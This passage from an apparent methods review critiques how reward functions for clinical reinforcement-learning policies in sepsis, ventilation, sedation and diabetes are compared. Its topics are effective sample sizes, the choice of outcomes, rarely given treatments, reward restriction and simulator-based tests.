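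Testing policies on records with a different time step required converting the treatments. A four-hour policy tested on one-hour records keeps its chosen dose level for all four hours. A one-hour policy tested on four-hour records repeats its first choice four times, because the records don't show how the patient changed within the four hours. This second conversion removes the main advantage of a one-hour policy, so even a shared test can favour some policies over others.

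These are the results on one-hour records for policies trained with a fixed model of the clinicians. The clinicians' survival rate was 94.09%.

| Time between decisions | Estimated survival | 95% interval | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82% | 93.47 to 97.90 | 47.7 |
| 2 hours | 96.26% | 94.12 to 97.98 | 46.6 |
| 4 hours | 97.58% | 94.03 to 99.39 | 25.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.33% | 91.60 to 96.42 | 49.6 |

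Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall. But with an effective sample size of about 48, one death changes the estimated survival by about 2 percentage points, so the gap between the one-hour and eight-hour policies is little more than the effect of one death. On four-hour records, the one-hour, two-hour and four-hour policies had almost the same estimated survival, between 94.87% and 94.92%.

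Sun and Tang also selected a separate policy for each combination of training step and test records, so the "one-hour policy" may differ between tests. For a comparison of rewards, it would be better to select each policy once and use it in every test.

### Choosing the outcomes

Mortality is the least disputable outcome, but it gives little information per patient. With 15% mortality and an effective sample size of 100, the 95% interval for one policy extends about 7 points either way, while most published gains are between 2 and 4 points. Tan and colleagues also object that mortality is "only a coarse summary" of how patients fare.

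Support-free days distinguish between survivors, but they combine death and organ support in a way that readers may not accept. If the count covers one week, a patient who dies on the first day scores 0, and so does one who spends the week on a ventilator and then recovers. A death on the eighth day does not lower the score. Researchers should therefore report mortality alongside support-free days.

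Recovery times are harder to handle because patients who die never recover. Suppose that under policy B, 80 of 100 patients survive and their shock lasts 20 hours on average. Under policy A, the same 80 patients do equally well, and another 10 survive after 65 hours of shock. The average recovery time among survivors is

$$\frac{80\times20+10\times65}{90}=25\text{ hours}$$

under A, compared with 20 under B. A looks slower because it saved ten very sick patients. Adjusting for patients' initial condition doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy itself influences who survives to be counted.

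An outcome defined for every patient, including those who die, avoids this. One option is the number of hours in the first 72 that a patient spends alive and free of shock. If the patients who die never come out of shock, the average is 42.3 hours under A and 41.6 under B, so A correctly ranks ahead. Another option is the share of all patients who are alive and out of shock by a fixed time. Either is clearer than giving patients who die an arbitrary recovery time.

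When policies are compared on several outcomes, there may be no policy that is best on all of them. Researchers can name one main outcome in advance and report the others beside it, or call one policy better only if it is at least as good on every outcome. Testing everything and highlighting the significant results risks mistaking chance differences for real ones. For example, four rewards give six pairs of policies, and comparing each pair on five outcomes takes 30 tests. Even if the policies were equally good, about one or two of those tests would likely be significant at the usual 5% level.

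It also helps to hold out an outcome that no reward used, as Xu and colleagues did with mortality when they checked their rewards. In the sedation study by Romero-Hernández and Camara, agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with less pain but higher mortality, so the policy would have looked harmless if pain had been the only outcome.

One policy was trained to reduce both pain and mortality, and the other only pain, so comparing them on mortality gave the first an advantage. Delirium would have been a fairer test because it appears in the records but in neither reward. The policy trained on both goals also had the stronger association with low pain, which is another reason for caution. If training had worked and the associations reflected the policies' effects, the pain-only policy should have done at least as well on pain.

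### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

No choice of outcome helps if a policy recommends treatments that rarely appear in the records. Alif and colleagues calculated ranges for policies in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, which show how many comparisons this lack of data can leave undecided. They counted a treatment as supported in a patient state if doctors gave it there more than 20 times.

Let $L$ be a policy's survival rate if every unsupported treatment is fatal, $M$ its survival rate under the simulator's default averaging rule, and $p$ the probability that a patient treated under the policy receives at least one unsupported treatment. The highest possible survival rate is $L+p$, which assumes that every patient who receives an unsupported treatment survives. If unsupported treatments are no better than the average of the supported ones, an assumption Alif and colleagues call "no hidden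 benefit", the upper limit falls to $M$.

Missing treatments leave the ranking of two policies uncertain unless one policy's lowest rate exceeds the other's highest. The table shows five of the 19 policies compared. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) can still choose unsupported treatments unless researchers block them.

| Policy | $p$ | Lowest survival, $L$ | Default rule, $M$ | Highest survival, $L+p$ |
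|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ, unsupported treatments blocked | 0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

The default rule ranks unrestricted BCQ third of the 19 policies, but its range overlaps so many others that the method doesn't place it above any policy, even with the assumption. The blocked version certainly beats it with the assumption (80.3% against at most 80.2%) but not without it (80.3% against at most 83.8%). Without the assumption, no policy certainly beats the clinicians, because even the best supported policy falls short of the clinicians' highest possible result, 89.2%.

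Alif and colleagues also compared 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. When at least one policy in a pair used unsupported treatments, the ranking held in only 6.6% of pairs without the assumption and in 46.3% with it. The latter figure fell to 24.9% when they allowed rare treatments to provide a tenth of their largest possible hidden benefit. For unrestricted BCQ, a tenth of that benefit is less than 0.4 percentage points of survival. The rankings that held were mostly between policies that use only supported treatments, whose survival rates don't depend on how the simulator fills the gaps.

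To test the method, they applied it to another sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the true outcomes. When they knew the effects of supported treatments exactly, none of the 152,237 rankings was wrong. When they estimated those effects from 2,000 or 10,000 simulated hospital stays, 10.6% were wrong. Most of these errors were in rankings of policies that used only supported treatments, so they came from ordinary estimation error, which the ranges don't cover. Confounding caused more errors, with 43.7% of the rankings wrong when the patient's state left out diabetes status.

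The same reasoning can be used to quickly check a comparison of rewards. Suppose one policy appears to save 3 more patients in every 100 than a second policy, which uses only supported treatments. If the first policy gives unsupported treatments to fewer than 3 in every 100 patients, the unknown outcomes of those treatments can't reverse the ranking. If it gives them to 10 in every 100, the ranking could reverse unless the researcher assumes something about the treatments' effects.

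### Restricting the rewards

Prasad and colleagues instead limit the choice of rewards to those whose policies can be evaluated from the records. They call a reward *consistent* if its policy's estimated value is within a chosen range of the clinicians' value, and *evaluable* if the lower confidence limit on that value is close enough to the estimate. A reward that meets both conditions is *admissible*. If a designer's proposed reward fails either condition, the researchers' algorithm searches for the closest admissible one.

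A test of this algorithm used 6,883 intensive-care admissions and policies that decide each hour whether to keep a patient on the ventilator. The reward has three penalties, for more than 48 hours of ventilation, for reinserting the breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. A reward with only the first penalty produced a policy with an effective sample size (ESS) of 2.0. The algorithm changed the penalty weights from (1, 0, 0) to (0.82, 0.13, 0.05), and the ESS rose to 13.3. When the weights started out equal, the ESS rose from 79.9 to 95.6.

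An ESS of 13.3 is still very small. A higher ESS means that the policy is easier to evaluate, usually because it is closer to what doctors already do, not that it treats patients better. The admissible rewards in this study put most of their weight on abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favours taking patients off late. Prasad and colleagues note that doctors tend to be too cautious about taking patients off, and say the method may reveal such bias. But if taking patients off earlier would be better, restricting the rewards could exclude the one that leads to earlier removal.

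To compare rewards, it seems better to train a policy under every reward of interest and report which policies the records can't evaluate. Researchers also need to choose patients with the outcomes in mind. Prasad and colleagues included only patients who were successfully discharged, so nobody could use those records to compare mortality.

### Counting outcomes in simulated patients

Diabetes researchers have compared rewards by running every policy on the same simulated patients and measuring the outcomes directly. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained insulin policies under four rewards, and they kept blood glucose within the target range 75%, 88%, 86% and 93% of the time. The last two rewards differ only slightly, in how steeply the penalty grows outside the range, so part of the 7-point gap between them may be chance variation in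 training. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared three rewards with identical networks and settings. The policy rewarded for staying within a zone kept glucose in range 83.5% of the time, more than either policy rewarded for staying near a single target. Time in range is close to what the zone reward encourages, so the comparison is partly circular.

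Ozoemelam, Lau and Dong ran a broader comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Site-of-Care Triage in a Sepsis Simulator*, using policies that choose both the treatment and the place of care, from remote monitoring to intensive care. They trained nine learning algorithms under five rewards, mostly with five random seeds, and scored every policy on mortality, discharge and use of intensive care. The original reward led to the lowest mortality for eight of the nine algorithms. This is not very surprising, since it gives 10,000 points for discharge and subtracts 10,000 for death, while the other four rewards cut both to 1,000 and most of them also add penalties for treatment or intensive care. No reward led to both the lowest mortality and the least unnecessary use of intensive care.

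Their results also show why the time horizon matters. Under the best policy, 13.6% of patients died and 42.4% went home, so 44% were still in care when the simulation stopped. When each algorithm used its best reward, eight of the nine had discharge rates between 37.6% and 42.4%, while their mortality ranged from 13.6% to 47.6%. The policies with lower mortality therefore mostly had more patients still in care, some of whom might have died later.

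Ozoemelam and colleagues blame the simulator for the lack of realistic policies. Its rules come partly from intensive-care records and partly from their own assumptions, but they applied it to patients in every setting. A reward may do best in such a simulator only because it suits the simulator's assumptions.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines simple physiological equations with a neural network to build a separate simulator for each of 770 sepsis patients, and tests policies on 70 of these patients. All the policies share one reward, based on SOFA and a penalty for vasopressor use, so the study doesn't compare rewards, but its test would suit such a comparison. It also reports how much of the time lactate, which is not part of the reward, stays below 4 mmol/L.

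The two measures can rank policies differently. Among policies trained for individual patients, those that chose when to adjust treatment had a lower average SOFA score than those with a fixed schedule (6.20 against 6.41). But they kept lactate in the safe range less of the time (96.0% against 97.5%) and ended with a slightly higher SOFA score. Each policy was trained with only one seed, so these small differences could be due to chance. The policies for individual patients were also trained and tested on the same simulators, an advantage a doctor would not have with a new patient.

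A more basic limit is that each simulator learned from one patient's record, which contains only the treatment that patient received, so the effects of any other treatment must come from the equations. Another limit is that the main results cover SOFA and lactate but not deaths.

*EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals. The model predicts how a patient would respond to different drugs, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose treatments for a given goal. The paper tries two goals, a lower SOFA score and lower mortality, and evaluates the policies both by WIS and in simulation. It reports how well the policies met their own goals. Running both sets of policies on the same simulated patients and recording both outcomes would have shown how much pursuing one goal worsens the other outcome.

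A planner can also exploit errors in the model it plans with. To guard against this, Pickard and colleagues planned with an early version of the model, saved 40% of the way through training, and evaluated the results with a later version. But both versions learned from the same confounded records, so they can share mistakes.

The model's response to steroids suggests that its errors could bias a comparison of rewards. When Pickard and colleagues simulated giving severely ill patients more steroid doses over the next 24 hours, predicted mortality fell from 38% with one dose to 12% with twenty. They call the decline consistent, although it was uneven at lower doses, and interpret the planner's preference for more steroids as agreement with clinical trials. Trials suggest that steroids probably reduce deaths in sepsis, but they don't support such a large benefit from extra doses. A comparison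 of rewards in this simulator would therefore tend to favour whichever reward led to the most steroids.
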